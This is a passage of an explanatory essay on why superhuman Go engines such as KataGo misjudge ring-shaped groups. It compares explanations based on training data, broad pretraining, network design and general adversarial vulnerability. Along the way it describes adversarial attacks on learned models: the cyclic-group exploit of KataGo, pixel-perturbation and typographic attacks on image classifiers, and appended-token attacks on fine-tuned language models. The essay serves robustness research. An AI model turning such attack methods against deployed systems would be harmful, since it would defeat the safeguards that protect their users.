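Other researchers make a more limited claim about foundation models, which developers train on large, varied data and then adapt to many uses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) calls them "a particularly promising approach to robustness" because pretraining raises accuracy on many kinds of unfamiliar input, while many other remedies work only for one narrow kind of change. It also lists exceptions, such as changes over time. According to *Foundation models in brief* (2022), large models and large training sets tend to be associated with robustness to distribution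 shift and to inputs that attackers design. These claims are about foundation models in general, so applying them to the gaps in Go engines requires a further inference.

Some people discussed that step after Pelrine's win. Vanessa Kosoy's forum post *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* (2023) treats the win as some evidence that current methods lack something important, however far they are scaled. One reply mentioned, without defending the idea, that some people expect scale to remove the need for so many training examples. In another reply, a commenter suspected that a language model tuned to imitate strong human Go players would be at least as vulnerable as the engines.

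### Why varied human data might help

The argument that broad human data leave fewer blind spots combines three ideas: many authors cover more situations than one player, text contains rules as well as examples, and a model trained on many subjects can apply what it learns in one to problems in another.

A self-play engine's games all come from one player with one aim, whereas web text comes from millions of people with many aims. A beginner asks why a group died, a teacher invents a problem, and a journalist reports on a game because it was strange. Wu says the few notable rings in professional play usually make the news among Go commentators. Because people write about unusual things, human text may give far more space to rare positions than their frequency in play would suggest.

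Text can also contain general rules that apply to positions nobody has played. An amateur player commenting on Kosoy's post gives the example of a capturing race between groups with 21 and 20 liberties. Anyone who knows that the group with more liberties wins can predict the result, while a search would have to look about 40 moves ahead. The rule also applies to ring-shaped groups, but only if the player counts the liberties correctly, and KataGo seems to miscount them.

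If Wu is right, KataGo double-counts a ring's liberties. Programmers usually avoid this kind of error by marking each point on a loop when they first reach it. A model trained on both computer code and Go might apply the same solution to a ring without having seen one captured. But it might not, since a model can learn a method in one setting and fail to use it in another.

### What CLIP showed about varied images

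The best evidence for (b) comes from image recognition research, mostly from 2019 to 2022. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1.2 million training photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, did much worse on pictures from other sources, such as sketches, artworks and household objects at odd angles. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), a standard classifier made five times as many mistakes on seven collections of such pictures as on ImageNet's own test images.

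The same paper introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match 400 million images from the web with the text that appeared with them. It could classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the possible classes, without training on ImageNet's labels. This shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other collections by up to 75%.

A better classifier usually does better on unfamiliar images too, so researchers needed to separate the effect of CLIP's training from its general strength. They used a measure called effective robustness:

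ρ = A − β(a)

where a is the model's accuracy on ImageNet, A is its accuracy on the new images, and β(a) is the accuracy on the new images that one would expect from an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same a. On one close copy of ImageNet, most classifiers lost 12 percentage points and CLIP models lost six. If an ordinary classifier and a CLIP model both scored 75% on ImageNet, they would score 63% and 69% on the copy, and the CLIP model's effective robustness would be six points.

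Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of the improvement: training set size, the kinds of image in the training set, the use of text in training, the use of text in testing, and the matching method. Earlier work had already given evidence against size, because training on a random part of the same collection lowered a model's accuracy without changing its effective robustness.

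To test whether text made CLIP more robust, Fang et al. (2022) collected the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model to match the images to this text and another to predict the images' usual class labels. The model trained on text was no more robust than the other. They concluded that the variety of CLIP's training images explained almost all of its robustness advantage. Text helped only indirectly, by letting developers use a huge mixture of web images without labelling them consistently.

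This supports the idea that varied data help by covering more situations. It doesn't support the idea that text helps by carrying concepts, but it is a weak test of that idea. In 94% of cases the text contained the name of the image's class, so it often worked as a label. For example, a photograph of a payphone had the title "A Phone Call at Night", which gives no information about payphones. The models trained on this text were also weak, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet.

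*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) cites a seemingly contrary result, in which models trained with captions adapted better to new tasks than models trained on images alone. That result depended on a large enough dataset and on descriptive, consistent captions. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the source of CLIP's robustness an open question.

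### Where the advantage ran out

CLIP had obvious gaps of its own. It read printed text well but got only 88% of handwritten digits right, worse than one of the simplest classifiers applied directly to the pixels. The researchers searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images like these digits. CLIP was also poor at counting objects, and its guesses of the distance to the nearest car could be close to random.

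CLIP's failure on handwritten digits looks much like proposition (a) applied to a model with broad data. CLIP did well on what its training data covered and badly on what they did not, even when the task was easy. If broad data help only by covering more cases, a broadly pretrained model will have fewer gaps than a narrow one but will still fail on whatever its data left out.

Broad training data can also add weaknesses. FAR.AI points out that people can fool CLIP by putting misleading words in a picture, which is called a typographic attack. CLIP is vulnerable to this only because its varied data taught it to read.

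The advantage also shrank when researchers trained the model further for one task. Fitting a classifier to CLIP's output with ImageNet's labels raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on the other collections fell slightly, and almost all of its effective robustness disappeared. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found that models pretrained on large datasets also showed effective robustness during further training but lost it by the end. Until then, it was greater when the dataset was larger or more diverse, or contained harder examples.

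This is a problem for (b) as a prediction about Go. A language model would probably need a lot of extra training on Go to play as well as KataGo, and that training might remove much of what it had learned from the broad data. But the evidence comes from image models and may not carry over.

### Pretraining and small deliberate changes

CLIP's gains were on images that nobody had altered to cause errors. An attacker can change an image's pixels so slightly that people see no difference but the classifier gives a different answer. Such an attack is closer to what the adversary did to KataGo, because both involve searching for a failure.

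Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, found that pretraining also improved accuracy under attack. Their best method beat the previous record by about ten percentage points. It used adversarial pretraining, which trains the model on attacked images during pretraining, so the improvement did not come from extra data alone.

Before the attack on KataGo succeeded, Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind it, thought the engine very probably had weaknesses. He was unsure how easy they would be to find, partly because more pretraining data had made image classifiers less vulnerable. Afterwards, he expected scale to improve robustness less than he had thought. He also told Scientific American that if researchers cannot solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there is little near-term prospect of fixing similar problems in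 ChatGPT.

### Evidence from text

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested language models on seven datasets whose test data differed from the training data in realistic ways. Pretrained transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, lost much less accuracy than older models. Larger models were not always more robust, but more diverse pretraining data could improve robustness.

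For rings, the most relevant result concerns rare exceptions. If most sentence pairs in the training data that share many words also mean the same thing, a model may learn to count shared words instead of comparing meanings. A few pairs will break the pattern, much as a few games break KataGo's method of counting liberties. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that pretrained models learned more from these exceptions, and that extra pretraining data helped most when the exceptions were scarce. But the gain did not extend to patterns the models had never seen. This limit may be weaker in the far larger models built since then.

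There is also evidence against a general benefit from pretraining. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models on noisy data and found the pretrained ones less robust than older designs.

The most recent account, the deep learning theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), takes a similar middle position. It says that broad pretraining helps by increasing coverage and teaching the model reusable features, but that a model can look robust only because the test resembles its pretraining data, and then fail when the goal, the way people interact with it or some hidden assumption changes. According to the text, it is still unsettled when pretrained features help or hurt on unfamiliar inputs, especially for chatbots, whose own behaviour affects the inputs they receive.

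### What the view should predict

If (b) is true, three things should follow, and researchers can check each of them.

A broadly pretrained model should make fewer bad mistakes on the inputs people actually give it, including the odd ones, than a narrow model that is equally strong on average. Effective robustness is a suitable measure because it accounts for average strength. In Go, researchers could compare how a broadly pretrained player and a self-play engine of the same strength judge unusual positions from human games. They would have to check that those positions and their solutions were not in the pretraining data.

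If broad human data leave fewer blind spots, attackers should have to work harder to find an exploit in a broadly pretrained model. Wang and colleagues reported their attack's compute as a percentage of KataGo's training compute. That measure would be misleading for a language model, because pretraining uses so much compute that an attack of the same absolute size would look tiny. The attack's total compute, or the number of times the attacker has to query the model, would be a fairer measure.

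FAR.AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) tests something close to this view. The researchers fine-tuned language models of different sizes on tasks such as spotting spam, then searched for ten tokens that would cause an error when added to the end of a message. Larger models tended to resist these attacks better, but the effect was weak. Chance differences between training runs could matter more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than making it ten times larger. All the models had the same pretraining data, so the experiment shows that size alone gives little protection. Testing breadth would require models of the same size pretrained on different data.

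On this view, a broadly pretrained model that is trained on examples of one attack should also resist attacks it has not seen. In a similar test in chess, practice on one fortress position did not help AlphaZero solve another. A model that had learned what a fortress is should do better.

FAR.AI's study gives this prediction some support. The researchers trained models to resist random tokens, then attacked them with a stronger method that changes one token at a time to maximize the chance of an error. The larger models kept much of their resistance, while the smaller ones did not. FAR.AI suggests that the larger models may have learned a general rule, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. But both attacks put ten tokens in the same place, so one simple rule could stop both. The largest model in this part of the study also had only about a billion parameters. A broadly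 pretrained Go player would have to withstand a new adversary, the same test that a repaired KataGo would have to pass.

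## The view that the network's design causes the failure

Propositions (a) and (b) both concern training data. A rival view is that the network's architecture causes the failure. On this view, KataGo's design makes a slightly wrong way of judging groups much easier to learn than the right one, and the wrong way works for nearly every group but fails on a large ring.

### Passing a count from stone to stone

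KataGo's network is convolutional. It holds a set of numbers for every point on the board, and each layer updates a point's numbers using the previous layer's numbers for that point and the eight points around it. Information therefore travels one point per layer, so a liberty on the far side of a large group affects a stone only many layers later. In an online discussion of the attack on rings, Wu compared this to the game of telephone, in which people whisper a message down a line.

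The easiest way to count liberties under this restriction is to keep a running total. If the total that reaches a stone from the east is three, and the stone has a liberty of its own to the north, the total that continues west is four. Another total runs through the group in the opposite direction, and the two together give the count for the whole group.

This way of counting liberties works for any group shaped like a tree, because every branch has an end where the count starts from zero. A ring has no end, so the count keeps going around it and adds the same liberties again.

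A made-up example illustrates the arithmetic, though it does not measure anything inside KataGo. Twelve stones stand in a line, each with one liberty that touches no other stone. At every layer, each stone takes the total from the stone on its left and adds one. The stone at the left end has no neighbour to take a total from, so its total stays at one and the other totals eventually stop growing. If the ends of the line are joined to form a loop, every stone has a neighbour to take a total from, and nothing stops the totals from growing.

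| Layers | Total at the right-hand end of the line | Total at any stone in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 24 | 12 | 24 |
| 36 | 12 | 36 |

Both groups have 12 liberties. After 24 layers, the ring appears to have 24. That would be enough to win a capturing race against an enemy group with 18, but the ring would lose. Stopping the count after 12 layers would give the right number for this ring but not for a longer line.

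The total would also be right for rings if the network kept track of which points it had already counted, but Wu points out that this takes more memory. In a convolutional network, it would use some of the numbers stored at each point, which the network needs for everything else it evaluates. Each layer also has its own weights, so the network would have to learn this tracking separately in each layer.

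Wu's account therefore depends on scarce data as well as on design, because large rings are too rare in self-play for the network to gain much from learning the harder rule. Small rings cause no trouble because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape. Wu is more than 70% confident in this combined explanation, though he allows that the details may be wrong.

### Checking the account against KataGo

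Wu tested the idea on three kinds of position. An enemy group was surrounded in all three, but the surrounding stones linked into a ring in only one. KataGo consistently misjudged the ring, whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the enemy group inside. It had no trouble with the other two kinds of position.

These tests are relevant to an objection from another participant in the discussion, who doubted that counting could fully explain the failure because KataGo solves simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo handles inside liberties until the group closes into a loop.

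He also ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero, on test positions by hand. All of them badly misjudged rings, but they share self-play training as well as their design.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that AlphaZero's network depended entirely on passing information between neighbours, and that one of his first improvements in KataGo was to let a single layer gather information from the whole board. KataGo still misjudges rings. A summary of the whole board may not help much, because it does not show which liberties belong to which group.

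Simple miscounting does not easily explain the failure, because the network's input marks every group with three liberties or fewer. KataGo therefore has the correct count for a ring that is close to capture, yet its estimate of who is winning often collapses only one move before the capture.

A broader version of Wu's account may explain this. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he suggests that the network may count eyes the way it counts liberties, by following the group in every direction until it reaches an end. A ring with one eye could then appear to have two or more, and so seem safe however few other liberties it had. A low liberty count would not correct that mistake until the ring had only one liberty left.

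A convolutional network like KataGo's can evidently learn to judge some rings if it trains on enough of them. Wang and colleagues' adversary uses KataGo's architecture and learned to win by capturing rings. Its estimates of who was winning changed much more slowly than KataGo's and were less confident. Such a network may not judge all rings correctly, since Wang and colleagues suspect that the adversary's own errors about rings contributed to some of its losses.

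### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the place in KataGo's network where a ring starts to make a difference. They recorded the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for a given position. The network has about 40 main layers, each with 256 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board.

They used their pairs of nearly identical positions, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The ring was doomed in a handmade pair and in a pair from a game between KataGo and one of the researchers, and safe in a pair from a game against the adversary. As a control, they added a pair in which the ring was already broken in both positions and the boards differed by an irrelevant stone.

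Up to layer 25, the activations for a complete ring and a broken one were fairly similar. At layer 26, a few channels differed sharply, and two of them stood out across the whole board. These two stood out in all three pairs with a ring, though less strongly when the ring was safe. They did not stand out in the control pair, so the difference came from the ring and not from the change of a stone.

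The researchers then compared nine versions of the network, the last two of which had trained on some games that started with rings on the board. Given one of the ring positions, all nine had similar activations in the early layers. The last two began to differ from the others in the middle layers, and differed much more from about layer 21. At layer 26, this training had shifted the same channels that differ between a complete ring and a broken one.

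This is good evidence that extra examples change how the network handles rings without any change to its design. It is weaker evidence for Wu's mechanism, because nobody showed that the two channels hold a count of liberties or eyes. They might instead reflect the network's evaluation of the position, which differs greatly between the two boards in a pair. Wang and colleagues caution that the channels may not be the root cause, since the trained versions start to differ before layer 26. The researchers also did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation would change.

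Wu's account would predict a late difference, because a count needs many layers to go round a large ring. But later layers also do most of the combining of local facts into an overall judgment, so other explanations would predict it too. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says people are still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

### Nim, a game with one exact rule

Wang and colleagues also describe a handmade position that Black can win by following a simple rule. Black has several separate groups, and whenever White plays between two of them, Black must connect those two immediately. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. They conjecture that the rule is hard for KataGo because Black has to follow it for a long time without a mistake.

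In some games, good play depends entirely on a rule of this kind. In *Impartial Games* (2022), Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on one of them, the children's game Nim. The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the paper, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026).

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves in every position. Chess and Go are not impartial, because each player has their own pieces or stones. Mathematicians have proved that, when the last player to move wins, every position in a finite impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap. If a network has trouble with Nim, this therefore suggests that it would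 have trouble with impartial games in general.

A short calculation shows who is winning. If the heap sizes are written in binary and every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, some move makes every column even, and that move wins. In one version the heaps start at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, or 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. The heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 have an even number of 1s in every column, so the winning move is to take the whole heap of nine.

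Parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even, is hard for neural networks to learn. A single counter can change the parity, so if part of the board is hidden, the rest may give no clue about who is winning. In chess or Go, half the board usually gives at least a hint.

Zhou and Riis chose an LSTM over a convolutional network because an LSTM can, in theory, compute parity perfectly. It reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained it by self-play with search. The table shows how often its value output correctly identified the winning side.

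| Heaps | Possible positions | Search passes per move | Accuracy of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50%, no better than guessing |

With seven heaps, the policy's favourite move was also hardly better than a random choice. Yet for about 420 rounds of training, the program kept improving against its own earlier versions. Someone who looked only at its self-play results would have thought it was learning the game.

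Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every legal position. The program looked like a champion at the start of five-heap Nim, where its policy gave the winning first move a probability of 97.9%. It was not an expert, because with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 its policy gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight from the largest heap, when the only winning move is to take seven.

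Search did not correct this mistake. The paper's percentages imply that the winning move received one of the first 65,536 search passes and about nine of the first 4.2 million. In a six-heap position, where the policy gave only 47.4% to the losing move it rated highest, 65,536 passes were enough to find the winning move. As in KataGo's search, a confident error in the policy can keep the search from finding the right move.

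### Coverage or the network?

Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments to test whether the program had seen too few positions. Both used five heaps, because that game has 3,840 positions and a program can visit them many times.

One experiment replaced the network with lookup tables that stored a separate policy and value for every position, and kept the rest of the training the same. The tables picked the right move about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network, but they were no better at judging who was winning.

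In the other experiment, the researchers changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. Parity no longer matters, and the best plan is to take one counter at a time to avoid running out of moves. The same network learned this within ten rounds of training.

Zhou and Riis conclude that the main problem is a "representational bottleneck" and not a lack of exploration. They add that self-play makes the problem worse, because the results of badly played games mislabel many positions. They had picked the network because in theory it can express the rule, although their phrase suggests that it cannot. They found that the network struggles to learn the rule from its own games.

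The controls are convincing for the smallest board, but the worst failure came with seven heaps, which allow 168 times as many positions. Zhou and Riis did not try lookup tables there, so poor coverage may have contributed. They also tested only one type of network, which treats the order of the heaps as meaningful although order makes no difference in Nim. They say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero's method can never master the game.

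Later work supports their emphasis on the network. In *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, Riis (2024) proposes giving the network several successive positions instead of one. Queen Mary University of London's demonstration page *NIM* reports that a network given only the current board tends to stay near chance, while one that also receives the previous board can learn a much simpler rule. If every column was even before the opponent moved, the change in one heap shows which columns the player must make even again, so the network no longer has to work out the parity of the whole board.

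Zhou and Riis found a milder version of the problem in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine with a large convolutional network. They built a position in which the pawns on one side of the board behave like a small game of Nim. The policy gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one, though the search corrected the error after a few positions. Ordinary chess seldom depends as heavily on parity as this position does, and search usually corrects the network's mistakes.

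The Nim results show that a network can fail to learn a rule even when it has seen nearly every position, but not that the same thing happens with rings in Go. In Nim no shortcut is even roughly right, so a program that has not learned the exact rule can only guess. In Go, Wu's running total is right for almost every group. The success of the adversary's network also suggests that judging a ring is easier to learn than parity on a large board.

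The design is more to blame if it prevents the network from learning to judge rings in general than if it only makes this harder to learn. Another commenter in the discussion with Wu imagined the first case. After training against an adversary that builds rings in the top left corner, the network would learn to avoid rings there. The adversary would then move to another corner, and the network would forget how to handle the first corner as it learned to handle the second. If the design only makes rings harder to learn, enough varied examples should eventually teach the network a rule that works in every corner.

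Changing the type of network would test the role of design more directly. The obvious candidate is a transformer, which can pass information between distant points in a single layer. However, Zhou and Riis cite theoretical work suggesting that transformers also fail at parity when the input is long enough. Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better on rings, and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

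## The view that every learned model has a bad worst case

A fourth view is that blind spots come from training in general, rather than from the particular games or networks used for Go engines. Training rewards good average performance, so every learned model still fails badly on some inputs, and a determined search will find them. If this is right, KataGo's trouble with rings is one case of a general fault, and a model trained on web text will have blind spots too.

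Ordinary training lowers the average penalty, and a huge error adds little to that average if it rarely occurs, as with rings in self-play. Worst-case performance depends on the largest penalty among all the inputs an opponent can bring about. An attacker can seek out inputs that are normally rare. KataGo's adversary, for example, steers almost every game towards a ring.

Making a system stronger does not necessarily close this gap. Wang and colleagues' attack worked on KataGo, which they chose partly because it should have been a hard target. KataGo beats people by a wide margin, and since a Go player always faces an opponent trying to win, good average play should predict good play against an attacker. Tseng and colleagues add that a Go attacker has only a limited set of legal moves each turn, and that a Go engine should not have to give up ordinary strength to become harder to exploit.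 Wang and colleagues conclude from the attack's success that "capabilities are not enough" and that robustness will take a dedicated effort.

If a hard target can be beaten, easier ones should be beatable too. But Wang and colleagues admit that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, in which case the KataGo result would be weak evidence about other systems. The case for a general fault therefore depends on evidence from outside Go.

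### A truck that becomes a car

Most of that evidence comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a truck that a classifier labels a car after a small change to the pixels. The classifier was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. It learned from labelled photographs, so neither self-play nor a convolutional network can explain its mistake.

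The attack calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value in the picture would increase the classifier's error. It moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that exceeds a fixed limit, and repeats. Stevinson and colleagues used 50 steps and five separate starts. In their main comparison, the limit was 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that one standard image classifier got 94.78% of ordinary test images right, but none once an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8. After more than a decade of work on defences, the most robust network shown in the paper's comparison still got only about 71% right under attack, and a stronger attack could lower that figure.

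In Go, by contrast, a player cannot change the board invisibly and has to reach a bad position through legal moves, while the opponent chooses every other move. Both attacks search for a failure, but that does not show that the mistakes have the same cause.

### Patterns that people do not see

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces them to patterns in the data that help with prediction but that people do not perceive. The paper defines a feature as any number computed from the input, such as how furry a picture looks. When a classifier has to separate two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f(x) that averages zero over all pictures is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker has made the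 most damaging allowed change to every picture. Many useful features are not robust, and nothing in ordinary training discourages a model from using them.

In one experiment, the researchers picked a class for each photograph, usually the wrong one, altered the pixels slightly until a standard classifier chose that class, and labelled the photograph with it. A person might see an obvious dog labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on only these pictures, and it did well on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. The slight alterations must therefore have carried real information about what cats look like in photographs.

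In another experiment, they instead built training pictures that kept only the features used by an attack-resistant model. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier that resisted attacks fairly well. However, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that its accuracy on natural images fell. Dropping the brittle features lowers average accuracy, which is why training for average accuracy keeps them.

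Wu's explanation of the ring partly fits this pattern, since a running total of liberties is useful in almost every game but an opponent can exploit it. However, people can see a ring and understand what went wrong, whereas the patterns in the cat experiment look like noise.

Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that brittle features explain every adversarial example. They cite another researcher's examples that do not use such features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also doubts that brittle features are a full explanation.

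### Too many features for the space

A more recent account looks at how networks store what they learn. Each layer holds a fixed number of values, and many researchers treat a concept such as "wheel" as a direction in the space those values define. A layer with 20 values has room for 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents 100 concepts, some directions must overlap, and activating one concept will slightly activate others. This packing is called superposition. The network's reading for concept j is

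a_j + the sum, over every other concept i, of a_i × (overlap of i and j)

where a is how strongly each concept is present. Suppose that 50 other concepts each overlap with "car" by 0.1. If one of them is present at strength 0.2, it adds 0.02 to the reading for "car", which the network can ignore. If all 50 are present at that strength, they add 1.0, as much as a car at full strength. Ordinary photographs hardly ever contain such a combination, so the packing costs little on average. An attacker can create it deliberately.

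Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 values. Networks that packed in more features were generally easier to attack, and training on attacked inputs made networks pack in fewer. They suggest that ordinary training keeps the average interference between features low, while training on attacked inputs keeps the maximum low. In a real image classifier, they could measure packing only indirectly and could not change it to see whether robustness changed.

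Stevinson and colleagues found that all 1,000 attacks on a toy network failed when it had enough room to keep its classes apart. They also found that attacks built for one toy network worked on another 98% of the time if the training data forced both to arrange their features the same way, and 5% of the time if it did not. Something similar might explain why an attack on KataGo also works on Leela Zero, although they did not study game engines.

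Stevinson and colleagues' results on real images are more mixed. The attack that made the classifier mistake a truck for a car also pushed it towards "ship" and away from "horse", as the overlaps between classes predicted. But this match depended on how tightly the network had to pack the classes. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 when ten classes were packed into two values, but only 0.16 when the network had ten values. They claim that packing is enough to cause vulnerability, and accept that other causes exist.

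*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) is the newest attempt to join the two accounts. In a toy network with 30 robust and 70 non-robust features, training on attacked inputs made the network drop exactly the 70 non-robust ones, leaving fewer features to pack. But the setup partly determines this result, because Elimadi made the robust features 30 times stronger than the others, and a network under attack would be expected to drop its weakest features first.

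Neither account is settled, but both link the failures to something that improves the model's average performance. If either is right, more training for average performance would create no pressure to remove them.

### What broad data would change

On this view, proposition (b) is at best half right. Broader data may make failures rarer on the inputs people normally provide, which would explain CLIP's better results on unfamiliar pictures. But it would not eliminate failures, and it would add some new ones, such as CLIP misclassifying an object that has misleading words written on it.

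Making failures rarer protects ordinary users much more than it protects against attackers. If a narrow model fails on one input in a thousand and a broad one on one in a million, ordinary users of the broad model meet a thousand times fewer failures, and someone trying inputs at random needs about a thousand times as many attempts to find one. But the attacks on image models and on KataGo use the model's responses at each step to move closer to a failure, so the effort needed to find one need not rise in proportion to its rarity.

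Before testing CLIP directly, Salvatore and colleagues studied standard classifiers. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a classifier was more than 90% sure that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For small pictures made of 3,072 numbers, the estimate was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The images that the classifier accepts as cats therefore vary in nearly every possible direction, so almost any picture should be close to one of them.

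CLIP had the same problem despite its varied training images. At full image size (150,528 numbers per image), the images that strongly matched a description such as "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 directions, while real photographs varied in about 20. A string of random letters gave much the same result as a real description. This is good evidence that broad data did not give CLIP anything like a human sense of what a bedroom looks like. It is weaker evidence about how hard CLIP is to attack, because the experiment did not test whether a narrower model would be easier to attack.

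It is also unclear how widely the geometric argument applies. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds strong evidence that vulnerability grows with the number of values in an image, but leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional space itself, the structure of real data, or the neural networks. If the cause is the networks, a different kind of learned model might not have this vulnerability.

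Superposition could make broad pretraining a disadvantage. A model trained on text about many subjects has more concepts to store, and unless the network grows to match, it has to pack them more tightly. Stevinson and colleagues note that one version of Meta's language model Llama 3 chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 values, but they did not test whether this makes the model easier to attack.

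### What could count against the view

This view is weak because it fits any result. Finding a blind spot supports it, and failing to find one can be blamed on too little searching. Proposition (a) is easier to refute because it implies that adding the missing positions should repair the engine.

The best reply is to distinguish whether a weakness exists from how hard it is to find. Wang and colleagues say that KataGo must have weak spots because perfect play in a game as complex as Go is out of reach. That is almost certainly true but not very informative. The view becomes testable if it includes the claim that an attacker can find a serious weakness with little effort.

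Tseng and colleagues define a measure of this called training-compute robustness. It is the smallest amount of computing needed to train an adversary that beats the victim in a chosen share of games while using no more computing per move than the victim does. Dividing this amount by the computing used to train the victim gives a relative measure. Without the limit per move, an attacker could win by searching deeper.

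An adversary that wins half its games should never need more training compute than its victim, because anyone could repeat the victim's training and get an equal player. If an adversary needed nearly that much, it would suggest that the victim has no weakness that can be exploited with little compute, which would count against the view. Wang and colleagues estimated that the adversary that attacks rings took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues put it at 10%, because they estimate that KataGo's training took about 21,700 processor-days, well above the earlier estimate.

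Such percentages are only upper limits on the compute an attack needs, because a better method might use less. They also depend on whether the adversary's earlier training is counted. Tseng and colleagues built one adversary by continuing to train the original one against an engine that had trained for only 563 days. The adversary's total training compute was 467% of the engine's, but the extra training alone used about 73%. The percentage can also rise as well as fall, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with much more training on attacks, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute to be practical.

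A serious mistake is not necessarily a blind spot, so Tseng and colleagues also compare the system with people. They imagine an all-knowing observer who can hand single decisions to a person of ordinary skill, without telling them what will happen next. The system is not "human-robust" if that person would consistently and deliberately do much better than it. KataGo fails this test because an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring in time. A position that neither the engine nor an amateur could handle would not count, so not every lost game supports the view.

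### What people expected beforehand

Predictions made before the attack would be a fairer test than explanations made afterwards. Gleave, who managed the project, described some in a comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. When he started, a number of people told him he was wasting his time. About half of those who gave him their view thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, while the other half thought weaknesses obviously existed and demonstrating one was pointless. Both groups were usually very confident.

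So at least some of the people Gleave spoke to correctly predicted, in line with the fourth view, that weaknesses existed. But this is his recollection of informal conversations, and he says he wishes he had run a survey. Knowing that weaknesses exist also doesn't tell us much about how hard they are to find.

After the team blocked the passing trick, they doubted that their method could beat the improved KataGo and considered cancelling the training run. They let it continue because they had idle processors. A few days later, the adversary found a strategy that worked, and its win rate jumped. If they had cancelled the run, KataGo would have looked much harder to exploit than it was.

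## What happened when KataGo's data and network were changed

In 2023, one reader of the forum post about the attack on KataGo called the result a curiosity at best, because new training would almost certainly solve the problem. Another suspected that the fault lay in convolutional networks, in which case training would only move the weakness elsewhere. Both predictions can now be checked, because Wu, the researchers behind the attack and a group in Taiwan have since changed the games that Go engines learn from, the kind of network they use, or both.

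### Adding rings to the self-play games

In December 2022, KataGo began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions that resembled the adversary's rings. It played both sides and learned from the results as usual. Go players online then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and adding these to the training raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent.

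Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games contain a large ring that could be in danger, so even the first batch, though it looks small, must have nearly doubled KataGo's supply of such games, and may have increased it by much more.

The original adversary had beaten the June 2022 network in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, but it won none of 50 games against a retrained network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against a KataGo network from May 2023, after which the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. The extra training took about 1,150 processor-days, roughly half of what the original adversary had needed. Wu had claimed only that KataGo should now be "partially resistant", which was about right.

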